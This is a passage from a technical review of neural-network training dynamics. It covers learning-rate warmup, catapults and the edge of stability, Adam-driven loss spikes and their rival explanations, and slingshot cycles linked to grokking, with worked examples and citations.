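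That is a good example of a stage boundary that partly reflects the schedule, though Liu and colleagues judged the breaks by eye from widely spaced checkpoints. After subtracting a fitted constant for each model, they fitted one power law to all four. It explained 98% of the variance as a function of τ and 93% as a function of steps. This comparison is only weak evidence about warmup, because the models also have different peak learning rates.

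### The jump in in-context learning

The best-known early stage in training language models is a sudden improvement at in-context learning, which means using earlier text to predict later text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measured this ability as the loss on the 50th token of a passage minus the loss on the 500th. The difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 within a narrow window. In the same window, the models formed induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

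The smaller models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* had one to six layers and trained for 10,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens. Their learning rate warmed up over the first 1.5 billion tokens. According to the paper's training details, the jump in these models came at roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens, so it began during warmup. But the main text gives a window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which would begin a billion tokens after warmup ended.

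Olsson and colleagues argue that the window in which the jump occurs doesn't match any scheduled change in learning rate, warmup or weight decay. Yet they acknowledge in their training details that warmup overlaps with the jump. They also rule out a cut in weight decay at about 5 billion tokens because it came well after the jump, but that is true only of the earlier window. The later window may describe larger models, which had far fewer checkpoints, but they don't reconcile the two.

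Suppose that the earlier window is right, the learning rate stayed at its peak after warmup, and progress followed τ. Without warmup, the jump would then have run from about 0.33 to 2.25 billion tokens. It would have ended at nearly seven times the token count at which it began, instead of three times, and so would have looked more gradual on a logarithmic axis.

Warmup alone can't explain the jump. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, didn't show it. A small architectural change that lets a single layer form induction heads produced the jump in a one-layer model and made it come earlier in a two-layer model, with training otherwise identical. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models also eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. These results are strong evidence of a real change inside the network. But none of the experiments varied the warmup, so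 they don't show how much it affected when the jump came or how abrupt it looked.

### When accumulated learning rate is the wrong clock

Replotting against τ works if the learning rate changes only how fast training moves along a fixed path. Noise violates this condition, because two runs with equal τ but different current learning rates have different noise floors.

Noise can also affect when a network leaves a saddle. If the two-weight network starts exactly at u = v = 0, only noise can push it away, and warmup makes the early pushes smaller. With gradient noise of constant size and η = 0.001, a 1,000-step warmup delays the typical escape by about 630 steps instead of 500. Replotting against τ would remove 500 of those steps and leave about 130.

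Adam complicates this further because it divides each parameter's step by a running average that changes during training. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on peaked distributions, Adam's loss curves coincided when plotted against τ only if the learning rate was small. At large learning rates, the loss was noisy and stopped falling. They treat Adam's effective step size as a constant multiple of the learning rate but leave open why this works, and in some of their runs the multiple seemed to depend on the target distribution.

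Runs with nearly the same accumulated learning rate, τ, can still produce different results. Qu and Liu (2026), in *Emergence of Induction Head Depends on Learning Rate Schedule*, trained a two-layer transformer on web text at constant learning rates of 0.00006, 0.0006 and 0.006. They stopped each run when τ reached 3, and none had formed induction heads. When they added a 100-step warmup to the run at 0.0006, induction heads appeared. The warmup reduced τ by only about 0.03, so a shift along the time axis can't explain the difference.

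Warmup did not help at 0.006, even after 5,000 steps. At 0.0006, large early gradients may have stayed in Adam's average and shrunk its later steps, as Kalra and Barkeshli observed in other networks. Qu and Liu call their work an early exploration, so the result needs repeating. If it replicates, warmup can affect whether an early stage occurs, as well as when.

### Warming up a trained model again

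People sometimes raise the learning rate again after a decay to continue training. The loss then rises for a while, which can look as if the model has forgotten something. A higher noise floor is enough to cause this rise, as in a run by Tissue and colleagues in which the learning rate repeatedly rose and fell.

After rewarming in a river valley, the loss can stay above its old value long after useful progress has resumed. In the earlier two-parameter valley, raising the learning rate from 0.01 back to 0.1 raises the noise floor by about 0.024, while the loss along the river falls by only 0.00001 per step. The total loss therefore takes about 2,400 steps to return to its old value, although the network moves downstream throughout. If the learning rate falls again before then, the loss can still end lower than it was before the rewarming.

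Raising the learning rate can also make training unstable, because sharpness that grew while the rate was low can exceed the stability limit of 2/η at the higher rate. Going from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers that limit from 200 to 20. Gilmer and colleagues found that a gradual initial warmup gives the network time to reach a flatter region, so slower rewarming should cause a smaller spike in the loss. The part of the loss increase that comes from the noise floor should depend mainly on the final rate.

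Subramanian, Ganapathiraman and Barrett (2024), in *Hop, skip, jump to Convergence*, found that when runs start from the same parameters, switching the learning rate partway through moves their loss curves closer together, both in simple theoretical cases and in large language models. We would expect this if part of the difference between the curves reflects the current learning rate rather than lasting progress. Rewarming can raise the loss by itself, and many people rewarm a model just as they start training it on new data, so a control run should use the old data with the same rewarming.

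## Instability from large steps: catapults and the edge of stability

When a training step is too large for the local curvature, the loss can rise even if the gradient contains no noise. In a quadratic bowl the loss would keep rising, but in a neural network it usually comes back down because the instability pushes the parameters into a flatter region. The training curves then show a spike in the loss and a fall in curvature, at a time that depends on the learning rate.

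### The 2/η limit

Take one parameter x with loss ½hx². The gradient is hx, so one step of gradient descent gives

x′ = x − ηhx = (1 − ηh)x

The parameter approaches the minimum only if 1 − ηh lies between −1 and 1, which means that h must be below 2/η.

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bowl with curvature 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. At η = 0.09, each step multiplies the distance along the steep direction by −0.8, so it shrinks. At η = 0.11 the factor is −1.2, and the loss from that direction grows by 44% per step. The flat direction converges in both cases. A single steep direction can therefore make training unstable, which is why the limit applies to the sharpness, the largest curvature. Momentum with coefficient μ raises the limit to (2 + 2μ)/η, or 3.8/η for μ = 0.9, and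 Adam has its own limit.

### A catapult in a two-layer linear network

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, found a network simple enough to solve in which instability ends by itself. It has m hidden units without a nonlinearity, incoming weights u and outgoing weights v. The only training example has input 1 and target 0. The output is f = u·v/√m and the loss is f²/2. The curvature is

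κ = (|u|² + |v|²)/m

which equals the sharpness wherever the loss is zero. One step of gradient descent changes f and κ to

f′ = f(1 − ηκ + η²f²/m)

κ′ = κ + (ηf²/m)(ηκ − 4)

These equations are exact. In a very wide network, f²/m is tiny at first, so κ hardly changes and f behaves like x in the bowl. If η is below 2/κ, f shrinks to zero. If η is between 2/κ and 4/κ, f grows until f²/m is no longer negligible. Since ηκ − 4 is negative, every step also lowers κ, and by more as f grows. Once κ is low enough, f shrinks again. If η is above 4/κ, both f and κ grow and training diverges.

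For example, let m = 100, κ = 2 and f = 1 at the start. The two thresholds are then 1 and 2. With η = 1.25, the curvature must fall below about 2/η = 1.6 before training can settle.

| Step | Output f | Loss | Curvature κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 1 | −1.48 | 1.10 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.94 |
| 3 | −2.90 | 4.19 | 1.85 |
| 4 | 3.42 | 5.84 | 1.67 |
| 5 | −3.10 | 4.81 | 1.39 |
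| 6 | 1.83 | 1.68 | 1.12 |
| 7 | −0.64 | 0.21 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The loss grows almost twelvefold in four steps, then falls to nearly zero in the next four, and the curvature ends at half its initial value. The loss starts falling slightly before κ drops below 1.6 because the term η²f²/m also shrinks f when f is large. With η = 0.75, the loss falls from the first step and κ only drops to 1.98.

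A catapult lasts longer in a wider network, but the number of steps increases only with the logarithm of the width m, because the output grows exponentially and has to reach roughly √m.

Lewkowycz and colleagues then tested the predictions on a fully connected network for handwritten digits and a large convolutional network for CIFAR-10 images, both trained with squared error. At learning rates above 2/κ, the loss rose and fell again within ten steps, and the curvature ended below 2/η. However, the predicted upper threshold of 4/κ was too low for networks with ReLU units, which remained trainable up to about 12/κ.

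They describe the changes in behaviour at these thresholds as phase transitions. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) similarly calls the change at 2/κ "reminiscent of a phase transition in dynamics", because it becomes sharper as width grows. In both cases, the transition is a change in how training behaves as the learning rate varies, not a change in a posterior.

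### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

A catapult at the start of training occurs because the initial sharpness is above 2/η. A run can also start below this limit and reach it later. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained networks by full-batch gradient descent, which computes every gradient from the whole training set and so has no sampling noise. While the sharpness was below 2/η, it tended to rise, a pattern they named progressive sharpening. In one image classifier trained with very small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6.

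Sharpness doesn't always rise. It rises less in wide networks and on easy tasks, and with cross-entropy loss it usually drops at the end of training. In language models, Zhou and colleagues found that sharpness is extremely low at initialisation, jumps after the first update and then falls steeply.

Once the sharpness reaches 2/η, it stays at or just above that value, and the loss fluctuates from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods. This regime is called the edge of stability. In a small network trained at η = 0.01, the sharpness rose to the limit of 200, and the parameters began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction. The swings grew for about 215 steps before the loss spiked and then resumed its uneven decline. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues saw the same behaviour in convolutional networks, a transformer and networks with batch normalisation.

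Staying below the limit would make training very slow. The classifier whose sharpness passed 2,200 would need at least 16,622 steps at a stable learning rate, but needed only 329 at 0.16.

For many of these networks, the sharpness curves at different learning rates coincided when plotted against accumulated learning rate, until each reached its own limit. Halving the learning rate therefore delays the bend in the curve and also moves it to twice the sharpness and farther along the path, so replotting against accumulated learning rate cannot line up the bends.

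### Why the run does not diverge

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained how the sharpness stays near the limit. Let S be the sharpness, x the displacement along the steepest direction and y = S − 2/η the amount by which the sharpness exceeds the limit. The rule for the bowl then becomes

x′ = −(1 + ηy)x

so the swings grow when y is positive and shrink when it is negative.

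The swings also affect y. They add ½Sx² to the loss, so downhill steps also move the other parameters towards lower S, just as gradient noise caused drift towards flatter walls on a level valley floor. A quadratic approximation of the loss misses this effect because it treats S as constant. Ordinary descent meanwhile pushes S upwards, with a strength p = −∇L·∇S. Writing q for |∇S|², the two effects together give

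y′ = y + η(p − ½qx²)

When the sharpness rises past the limit, the swings grow until they push it back below the limit. The swings then fade, and the cycle repeats. The rise in sharpness and the reduction caused by the swings balance when x² = 2p/q. In experiments on two image networks and a small transformer, the equations closely tracked both loss and sharpness, and the runs settled near the balance point after a few cycles.

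The theory takes progressive sharpening as given and allows only one unstable direction. With several, the motion becomes much more chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoided this difficulty by following only the average path. For a single unstable direction, this path obeys

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

where σ² is the average of x². The requirement that S remain at 2/η fixes σ² at 2p/q, the same balance as before. The equation amounts to removing from the gradient whatever part would raise the sharpness further. Below the limit σ² is zero, and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow. For several unstable directions, a matrix takes the place of σ².

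The average loss that one would measure during training is

L(w) + σ²/η

The first term is the loss along the averaged path, and this loss never rises; the second term comes from the swings. This prediction closely matched the smoothed loss curves of several kinds of network, but was less accurate at very large learning rates and, on some tasks, with cross-entropy loss.

The central flow holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η, but in real runs the sharpness overshoots this limit when it first reaches it. *Edge Flow* (2026) reproduces the overshoot by letting the size of the swings lag behind the sharpness. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the central flow as a formal limit of gradient descent, and *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) extends it to momentum.

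### What changes with small batches

With small batches, the sharpness of the full loss levels off below 2/η, and smaller batches keep it lower. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) measured the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient, then averaged over batches, giving larger gradients more weight. This batch sharpness rose to 2/η and stayed there for a range of batch sizes, learning rates and networks. A run can therefore be at the stability limit even when its full-batch sharpness is well below 2/η.

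Momentum raises the limit on sharpness in full-batch training, but *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) reports that it lowers the limit for small batches, where increasing momentum during a run can trigger a catapult.

Small batches can also cause catapults at a constant learning rate, because some batches have unusually high curvature. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Catapults in SGD*, trained three networks on 128 images in batches of 32 and looked at every step on which the training loss rose. On 95% to 97% of those steps, the learning rate was above the limit for the current batch. They don't report how often a step above the limit failed to raise the loss, so exceeding the limit may be a less reliable predictor of a rise than these figures suggest.

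Gradient noise alone also makes the parameters fluctuate, so Andreyev and Beneventano propose distinguishing it from instability by raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch during the run. Fluctuations caused by noise widen a little and settle again, whereas the loss shoots up in a catapult if curvature is limiting the run. In their experiments, catapults followed such changes only after the batch sharpness had reached 2/η.

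### How schedule changes move the ceiling

The ceiling on sharpness is 2/η, so it moves whenever the schedule changes the learning rate. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained a network at η = 2/200 until it reached the edge of stability, then cut the learning rate to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately began to rise from about 200 and stopped near the new ceiling of 300.

The loss should respond to this cut in two ways, one fast and one slow. A direction with curvature 200 is stable again, and each step multiplies the swing along it by 1 − 200 · 2/300 = −1/3. The swing's contribution to the loss therefore shrinks to a ninth of its size with each step, so a contribution of 0.04 before the cut falls to about 0.0005 after two steps. The loss drops suddenly even though full-batch training has no noise floor to lower. The slower response comes from the part of the gradient that the sharpness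 limit had cancelled. Training can now follow that part again, so the loss on the averaged path falls faster per unit of accumulated learning rate until the sharpness reaches the new limit.

A cut in the learning rate can thus make the loss fall while the curvature rises. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in their opposing staircases, where the loss fell while the estimated λ rose. Anyone who reads a rise in curvature as a rise in complexity could mistake the effect of the cut for a move to a more complex solution.

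Raising the learning rate lowers the ceiling on stable sharpness, and a catapult follows if the current sharpness is above the new ceiling. Zhu and colleagues repeatedly raised the learning rate during full-batch training and got a new catapult each time. The network eventually trained stably at a learning rate that would have made it diverge at the start.

The ceiling also moves in language-model training. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-style transformers with Adam and a warmup-stable-decay schedule. Warmup pushed down the sharpness, adjusted for Adam's step sizes. The sharpness then stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose during the final decay, so its curve bent where the schedule changed. The same effect probably explains why Belloni and colleagues saw the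 sharpness rise during the decay in both of their networks.

Measuring sharpness in large models takes a lot of compute, so Kalra and colleagues also used a measure that takes less. They searched for the smallest learning rate at which the next step would raise the loss, and divided 2 by it. On public checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter language model OLMo-2, this measure showed progressive sharpening throughout training. It depends on both the direction of the update and the landscape, so it can differ from the true sharpness. In one small full-batch run, it stayed nearly constant early on while the true sharpness was already rising, then jumped to the limit. A jump in this measure can therefore reflect a change in the direction of the steps rather than in the curvature.

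### Why these events have no direct Bayesian counterpart

The threshold for instability depends on the learning rate η, which does not appear in the free energy. Two runs with identical posteriors can therefore differ in whether they go through a catapult.

As in the one-parameter bowl, changing the curvature also leaves λ unchanged as long as the curvature stays above zero. More generally, Cullen and colleagues cite a proof that λ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates, but such a change can alter the curvature. For example, measuring a parameter in units ten times larger makes the curvature along it a hundred times greater.

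The two-layer linear network shows that a catapult can matter little to the posterior. Its zero-loss solutions are the points where u·v = 0. At each of them with κ above zero, only one direction raises the loss, so λ is ½ at both κ = 2 and κ = 1. For large n and a flat prior, equally large neighbourhoods of the two solutions differ in free energy by ½ log 2, or about 0.35, so the flatter one holds about 1.4 times as much probability. This ratio doesn't grow with n, so the posterior doesn't suddenly move at a critical sample size. Gradient descent with η = 1.25, however, cannot settle at κ = 2.

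*Rod Flow* (2026) gives another example, with the loss √(1 + x²y²). Its minima lie on the two axes, and the sharpness at the point (x, 0) is x². If η = 0.5, the sharpness limit is 4, so a run near (3, 0) bounces across the valley until x falls to about 2. Gradient flow would settle at the nearby minimum. λ is again ½ before and after the move.

The argument applies only to curvatures that remain above zero. If a catapult flattened some directions completely, λ could fall.

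### New features after a catapult

When a network is trained on many examples, a catapult can change what it computes on new inputs. Zhu and colleagues studied this by measuring which input directions most affect the output. They took the gradient of the output with respect to the input, averaged its outer product with itself over the data, and compared the result with the same matrix for the true function. An alignment of 1 between the two matrices means that the network's output depends on the right directions in the right proportions. For real images, where the true function is unknown, they used a state-of-the-art model in its place.

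Raising the learning rate several times during full-batch training caused several catapults. Runs with more catapults had higher alignment and lower test error. The benefit appeared on synthetic tasks in which only a few input directions matter, such as predicting the product of two inputs. It largely disappeared on a task that used all directions, which suggests that catapults help a network ignore irrelevant inputs.

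They also compared batch sizes at a fixed learning rate on a synthetic task. Going from the full batch of 2,000 to batches of 5 caused more catapults, raised the alignment from 0.81 to 0.95 and lowered the test loss from 0.74 to 0.42. At a learning rate 20 times lower, batch size made little difference. Catapults may not be the cause, because gradient noise also grows with smaller batches and larger learning rates. The full-batch experiment is better evidence because it has no such noise, but its runs with more catapults also ended at higher learning rates.

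Other results suggest that the ceiling on sharpness affects features even without a single large spike. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) started from points on the central flow and continued with gradient flow, which has no such ceiling. The neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes the outputs on others, was less well aligned with the correct answers under gradient flow than on the central flow.

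The effect does not always improve a network. Lewkowycz and colleagues compared runs that had the same accumulated learning rate and ended at the same low rate. Their large convolutional network was most accurate when trained above 2/κ, but a simpler one had about the same accuracy at rates up to the highest usable one.

The optimizer can therefore trigger a catapult that still leads to a new solution, and the move may even have a Bayesian antecedent. We can't tell from the spike alone whether the solution changed. In the two-layer linear network, the solutions at κ = 2 and κ = 1 both output zero for every input, whereas the networks of Zhu and colleagues made different predictions on new data.

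## Adam's memory of past gradients and loss spikes

Adam divides each parameter's step by the square root of v, its running average of squared gradients. Because v changes slowly, it can be out of date, and Adam's steps can then become too large for the curvature even at a constant learning rate. When this happens, the loss rises suddenly and usually falls again soon after. This spike can look like the border between two stages on a training curve.

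### Preconditioned sharpness and the 38/η limit

Dividing by √v affects stability in the same way as rescaling each parameter. For a single parameter, a curvature of h acts like a curvature of h/√v. With many parameters, the corresponding quantity is the preconditioned sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of P⁻¹H, where H is the Hessian and P is a diagonal matrix with entries √v + δ.

To find the limit, take one parameter w with loss ½hw², hold v fixed and write k for h/√v. Ignoring bias correction and δ, Adam's rules are

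mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)hwₜ

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηmₜ/√v

The step before gives ηmₜ₋₁/√v = wₜ₋₁ − wₜ, and substituting this removes m:

wₜ₊₁ = [1 + β₁ − η(1 − β₁)k]wₜ − β₁wₜ₋₁

At the edge of instability, w changes sign at every step without shrinking, so wₜ₊₁ and wₜ₋₁ both equal −wₜ. This requires η(1 − β₁)k = 2 + 2β₁, or

k = (2/η) · (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

For β₁ = 0.9, the limit is 38/η. This is ten times the limit for ordinary momentum because Adam averages past gradients instead of adding them up.

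The real Adam keeps changing v, so this limit might not apply to it. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) tested this by training an image classifier on full batches and varying η, β₁ and β₂ in turn. The preconditioned sharpness rose and then levelled off close to the predicted limit each time, even at β₂ = 0.9, where v changes quickly. The same happened in three other image networks and with eight related optimizers, each with its own limit. At extremely small learning rates, the preconditioned sharpness sometimes levelled off lower. It also stayed below the limit with small batches, as ordinary sharpness does under SGD.

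Under plain gradient descent, the sharpness stops rising once training reaches the stability limit, but under Adam it can keep rising. At a low learning rate, Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues saw instability enlarge the gradients, which raised v and brought the preconditioned sharpness back below the limit while the ordinary sharpness kept rising. At a higher learning rate, both kinds of sharpness fell, as in a catapult. So Adam can regain stability by changing v, by moving to a flatter region, or both. Changing v can't alter λ, because v is not part of the loss.

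### A spike on a loss with constant curvature

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, traced many spikes to the delay in v. Their simplest example is the loss ½θ², whose curvature is 1 everywhere, so gradient descent converges at any learning rate below 2. Adam, with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, lowered the loss steadily and then produced a spike, even at learning rates far below 2.

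As θ approaches the minimum, its gradient and v both shrink, so the effective step η/√v grows. In the experiments, the loss spiked when η/√v reached about 38, regardless of the learning rate. With a lower learning rate, v had to shrink further before the loss spiked.

In one run, the effective step crossed the limit at step 782. The gradient then began to grow, but it was still so small compared with √v that v kept shrinking by almost exactly the factor β₂ per step and did not recover until step 845. At that rate, √v would have fallen by about 27% over the 63 steps, leaving the effective step roughly 37% above the limit. When the gradient became large enough to raise v, the effective step fell and the loss came down again.

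Bai and colleagues divide this cycle into five stages, meaning stages of a spike rather than of training as a whole:

1. The loss falls steadily.
2. Gradients become small, and v decays.
3. The effective step passes the limit, and the loss rises while v is still falling.
4. The larger gradients raise v.
5. The effective step drops below the limit, and the loss falls again.

They prove that this sequence occurs on ½θ² without momentum if β₂ is close enough to 1. They also prove that for such β₂, a learning rate that decays as a power of time (with an exponent below 1) can't keep Adam stable forever.

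The delay depends strongly on β₂. Suppose β₁ = 0 and the gradient is a thousandth of √v when the effective step crosses the limit. If v keeps decaying, the gradient takes about 12 steps to catch up with √v for β₂ = 0.9, 38 steps for 0.99 and 118 for 0.999. At a low β₂, the initial gap would usually be smaller because v follows the gradient more closely. In the experiment with β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.5, the loss oscillated slightly but had no large spike.

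This bowl has a single minimum, with λ = ½, so the spike can't be a move between solutions.

### Predicting spikes in larger networks

With many parameters, the loss can keep falling for a while after the preconditioned sharpness passes its limit, since only the steepest direction is unstable. Bai and colleagues therefore measure the curvature along the gradient g. For plain gradient descent, one step changes the loss by approximately

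−η|g|² + ½η²gᵀHg

so the loss rises if gᵀHg/|g|² is above 2/η. For Adam, they replace H with the preconditioned Hessian and adjust for momentum.

In a small network trained with Adam on full batches, the preconditioned sharpness exceeded its limit at ten points, but the loss spiked at only seven. The curvature along the gradient exceeded the limit at those seven. In another small network, the preconditioned sharpness crossed its limit at step 179, and the curvature along the gradient crossed at step 184, when the spike began. Raising δ to 0.1 at step 184 capped the effective step size and removed the spike. This is strong evidence that the optimizer caused the spike, because the runs with and without the change had the same weights and loss function at that step.

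They then trained a transformer with about 10 million parameters on synthetic sequences, and its loss spiked seven times. Before each spike, v for the embeddings and some attention weights shrank by a factor of 0.999003 per step. This is almost exactly β₂ = 0.999, so new gradients were adding almost nothing to v. Batch noise made the curvature measure unreliable at single steps, but all seven spikes matched periods when it stayed above the limit for three steps in a row. The test at each step also uses the following step, so it is better at identifying spikes than at forecasting them.

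Lowering β₂ to 0.9 reduced the spikes. It also reduced them in a 187-million-parameter language model trained on 100 billion tokens, where Bai and colleagues examined the curvature around one representative spike. Their proofs cover only the one-parameter bowl, and they acknowledge that the shape of the loss probably also contributes in large networks.

An earlier study of image-and-text models, *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023), also found that v lagged behind the squared gradients. It tracked the root mean square of g/√v in the layer that first processes the image. This value, which should be near 1, jumped one to eight steps before 28 of 30 loss spikes. Lowering β₂ removed the spikes, though too low a value slowed learning. The paper attributes the spikes to a sudden change in the training signal that enlarges the gradient while v is still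 small. The timing doesn't rule out that instability enlarges the gradient first.

### Rival explanations of loss spikes

Li, Xu and Zhang (2023), in *Loss Spike in Training Neural Networks*, attribute spikes to terrain that gets sharper as the loss gets lower. Li and Xu later also worked on the Adam study by Bai and colleagues. Their example is

f(x, y) = (50x + 200)y² − x + 5

Along the lowest path, y = 0, the loss falls as x grows, but the curvature in the y direction, 100x + 400, rises. At η = 0.004, plain gradient descent becomes unstable at x = 1, where the curvature reaches 2/η = 500. The swings in y then grow, and once |y| is above about 0.14, the slope along x reverses and gradient descent moves back toward smaller x, where the curvature is lower. They saw the ordinary sharpness cross 2/η during spikes in several networks trained by gradient descent. So a spike doesn't require a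 lagging v, and the bowl example shows that it doesn't require changing curvature either.

*A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) starts from vanishing gradients in a network's early layers. When these gradients fall far below δ, Adam barely changes the layers' weights. With nearly constant weights and very large batches, successive gradients become similar. Then a rare batch produces a gradient above δ. The updates jump to full size across the whole layer, which makes the next gradients larger and starts a chain reaction.

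In a model with 546 billion parameters, four layers had gradient norms well below δ = 10⁻⁸, and gradients in the early layers grew one step before the loss did. Models with 7 and 30 billion parameters had no loss spikes, and their updates didn't show the unusual pattern that the theory associates with spikes. But the theory can't explain the spikes that occur when Adam minimizes ½θ², because those occur without a rare batch or separate layers.

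Bad data, the simplest explanation for loss spikes, can't alone account for the spikes in the training of PaLM, a large language model from Google. Molybog and colleagues recount that when PaLM's developers restarted from about 100 steps before each spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches, the spike did not return. But the skipped batches caused no spike when the developers used them later.

Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, found that at deliberately high learning rates, skipping batches with an extreme loss and returning to an earlier optimizer state only postponed the spikes. A few tokens can produce most of a spike's height. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss removed the visible spikes but made the model learn less well. Replacing the last word before one token with a comma cut the loss on that token from 610 to 12.7.

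The explanations differ in what they predict:

| Explanation | Expected before a spike | Change that should prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Lagging v | v decays at the rate β₂ while gradients start to grow | Lower β₂, or a larger δ |
| Sharper terrain at lower loss | Ordinary sharpness rises past the limit | Lower learning rate |
| Vanishing early-layer gradients | Gradients in some layers fall below δ, then jump | Skipping the batch that triggers the jump |
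| Bad batches | An unusual batch, whatever the optimizer state | Removing that batch permanently |

The evidence for a lagging v is the most direct, because changing β₂ or δ changes the spikes, but it doesn't cover every case. Molybog and colleagues and Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues both saw spikes at β₂ = 0.95, a value often recommended for avoiding them. The second group also studied slow rises in loss that never reverse. In those cases, Adam had shifted the model's output scores far from zero, which made rounding errors grow. Computing the output layer in higher precision kept training stable, so a rise in loss can also come from numerical error.

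### Loss spikes as false stage boundaries

Loss spikes can occur throughout a long run. Two reports on large language models, *K2-V2* (2025) and *K2-Horizon* (2026), flag a spike when the loss is far above its recent typical value. The vast majority of spikes in *K2-V2* came in the first 40% of training, but only 52% did in *K2-Horizon*'s 32-billion-parameter model. The gradient norm gave little warning of spikes in that model.

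Smoothing a loss curve can make a spike look more like a training stage. If the loss rises by 3 for ten steps, a moving average over 1,000 steps shows a block 0.03 high and about 1,000 steps long, with an abrupt edge at each end. The block's height is six times the improvement that the fit of Tissue and colleagues predicted for 1,000 further steps at a constant learning rate. A running average with a decay rate of 0.99 jumps by 0.29 and is still 0.04 too high 200 steps after the spike, so its slow decline can look like learning. A running median over 101 steps would hardly change.

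Loss spikes can also distort complexity estimates. A checkpoint saved during a spike isn't at a local minimum, so its estimated λ can differ sharply from the estimates before and after it, creating two apparent stage boundaries. A simple precaution is to discard that checkpoint or compare it with others a few dozen steps away.

Some spikes coincide with scheduled changes. In *COPUS* (2026), which changes the batch size during training, the loss spiked most visibly when the batch and learning rate increased together. The paper attributes this to v still reflecting the old gradient scale. The higher learning rate is probably more important, because a larger batch has less gradient noise, so the old v should be too large, which makes steps shorter.

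Published curves may also omit spikes. *K2-V2* went back to an earlier checkpoint after wide, harmful spikes and joined only the parts of the run that led to the final model. A stage boundary in such a curve needs checking against the record of restarts.

### Restarting with an empty optimizer state

If a restart loads the weights but not m and v, Adam has to build up both averages again. Its first step then changes almost every parameter by the full learning rate, as at the start of training. When gradients are mostly noise, a typical step at β₁ = 0.9 is only about 0.23 times the learning rate, so the first step after the restart is more than four times as large as usual.

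Resetting Adam's state can create a loss spike. On the loss ½θ², let θ = 10⁻⁶, √v = 10⁻⁴ and η = 0.001. The effective step η/√v is 10, below the stability limit of 38. After a reset, v starts from the current squared gradient, 10⁻¹², and the first step takes θ to about −0.001. The loss grows almost a millionfold, even though the reset didn't change the weights.

A reset can also remove a spike if v is too small for the gradients that follow. Suppose a parameter's gradient suddenly becomes a hundred times √v and stays there. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, Adam's steps grow to about 6.5 times the learning rate. After a reset, the same gradients give steps equal to the learning rate. The timing of a spike after a restart can therefore depend on what the checkpoint contained. A short warmup would also make the first steps smaller.

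### When the network after a spike is different

Like the catapult effect, a loss spike can change what the network has learned. Bai and colleagues trained transformers on 1,800 short sequences and tested them on 200 others. After some spikes, the training and test losses both started falling again. After others, the test loss either fell rapidly from a high value or stopped improving while the training loss kept falling. In the worst case, neither loss recovered. The curvature along the gradient exceeded the limit in all four cases, so we can't predict a spike's effect from this cause alone. Comparing the network's predictions on new data before and after the spike is more informative.

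The weights can also become simpler after a loss spike. Li, Xu and Zhang trained identical small networks at a low and a high learning rate. Only the high rate produced a spike, and afterwards the incoming weights of many hidden units pointed in a few shared directions. Such a network is equivalent to a smaller one and has more degenerate directions, so its λ could be lower. But the higher learning rate could have caused both the spike and the alignment, because in their measurements the weights became more aligned as sharpness fell, whether or not the loss spiked.

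## Slingshot cycles late in training and their disputed link to grokking

Grokking is a sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. Definitions differ on how long the delay must be. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), for example, requires test accuracy to rise above 95% at least 500 passes through the data after training accuracy reaches 100%. In some runs, repeated loss spikes accompany the rise, and researchers dispute whether the spikes cause it.

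### The slingshot cycle

In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer with about 450,000 parameters on division modulo 97. They used Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 and without weight decay, which would have shrunk all weights slightly at every step. Training accuracy was high by about step 300, but test accuracy began to rise only after 100,000 steps.

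In the meantime, the run repeated a cycle. Once the network classified every training example correctly, the norm of its last layer (the overall size of those weights) grew quickly, while the features (the activations that feed into this layer) hardly changed. Then the training loss spiked and the network got some training examples wrong again. At the same time, the curvature along the update direction peaked and the features shifted rapidly. The norm then levelled off until the next cycle. Test accuracy typically jumped when the norm stopped growing.

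Thilak and colleagues saw slingshots with Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, but not with Adagrad or SGD. AdamW applies weight decay separately from Adam's averages, and RMSProp is similar to Adam but has no momentum. The transformer trained with SGD also failed to generalise, even after 1.5 million steps, three times as many as in the Adam runs. With Adam, slingshots appeared on all 18 arithmetic datasets in one set of experiments, and also in image classifiers and a six-layer linear network.

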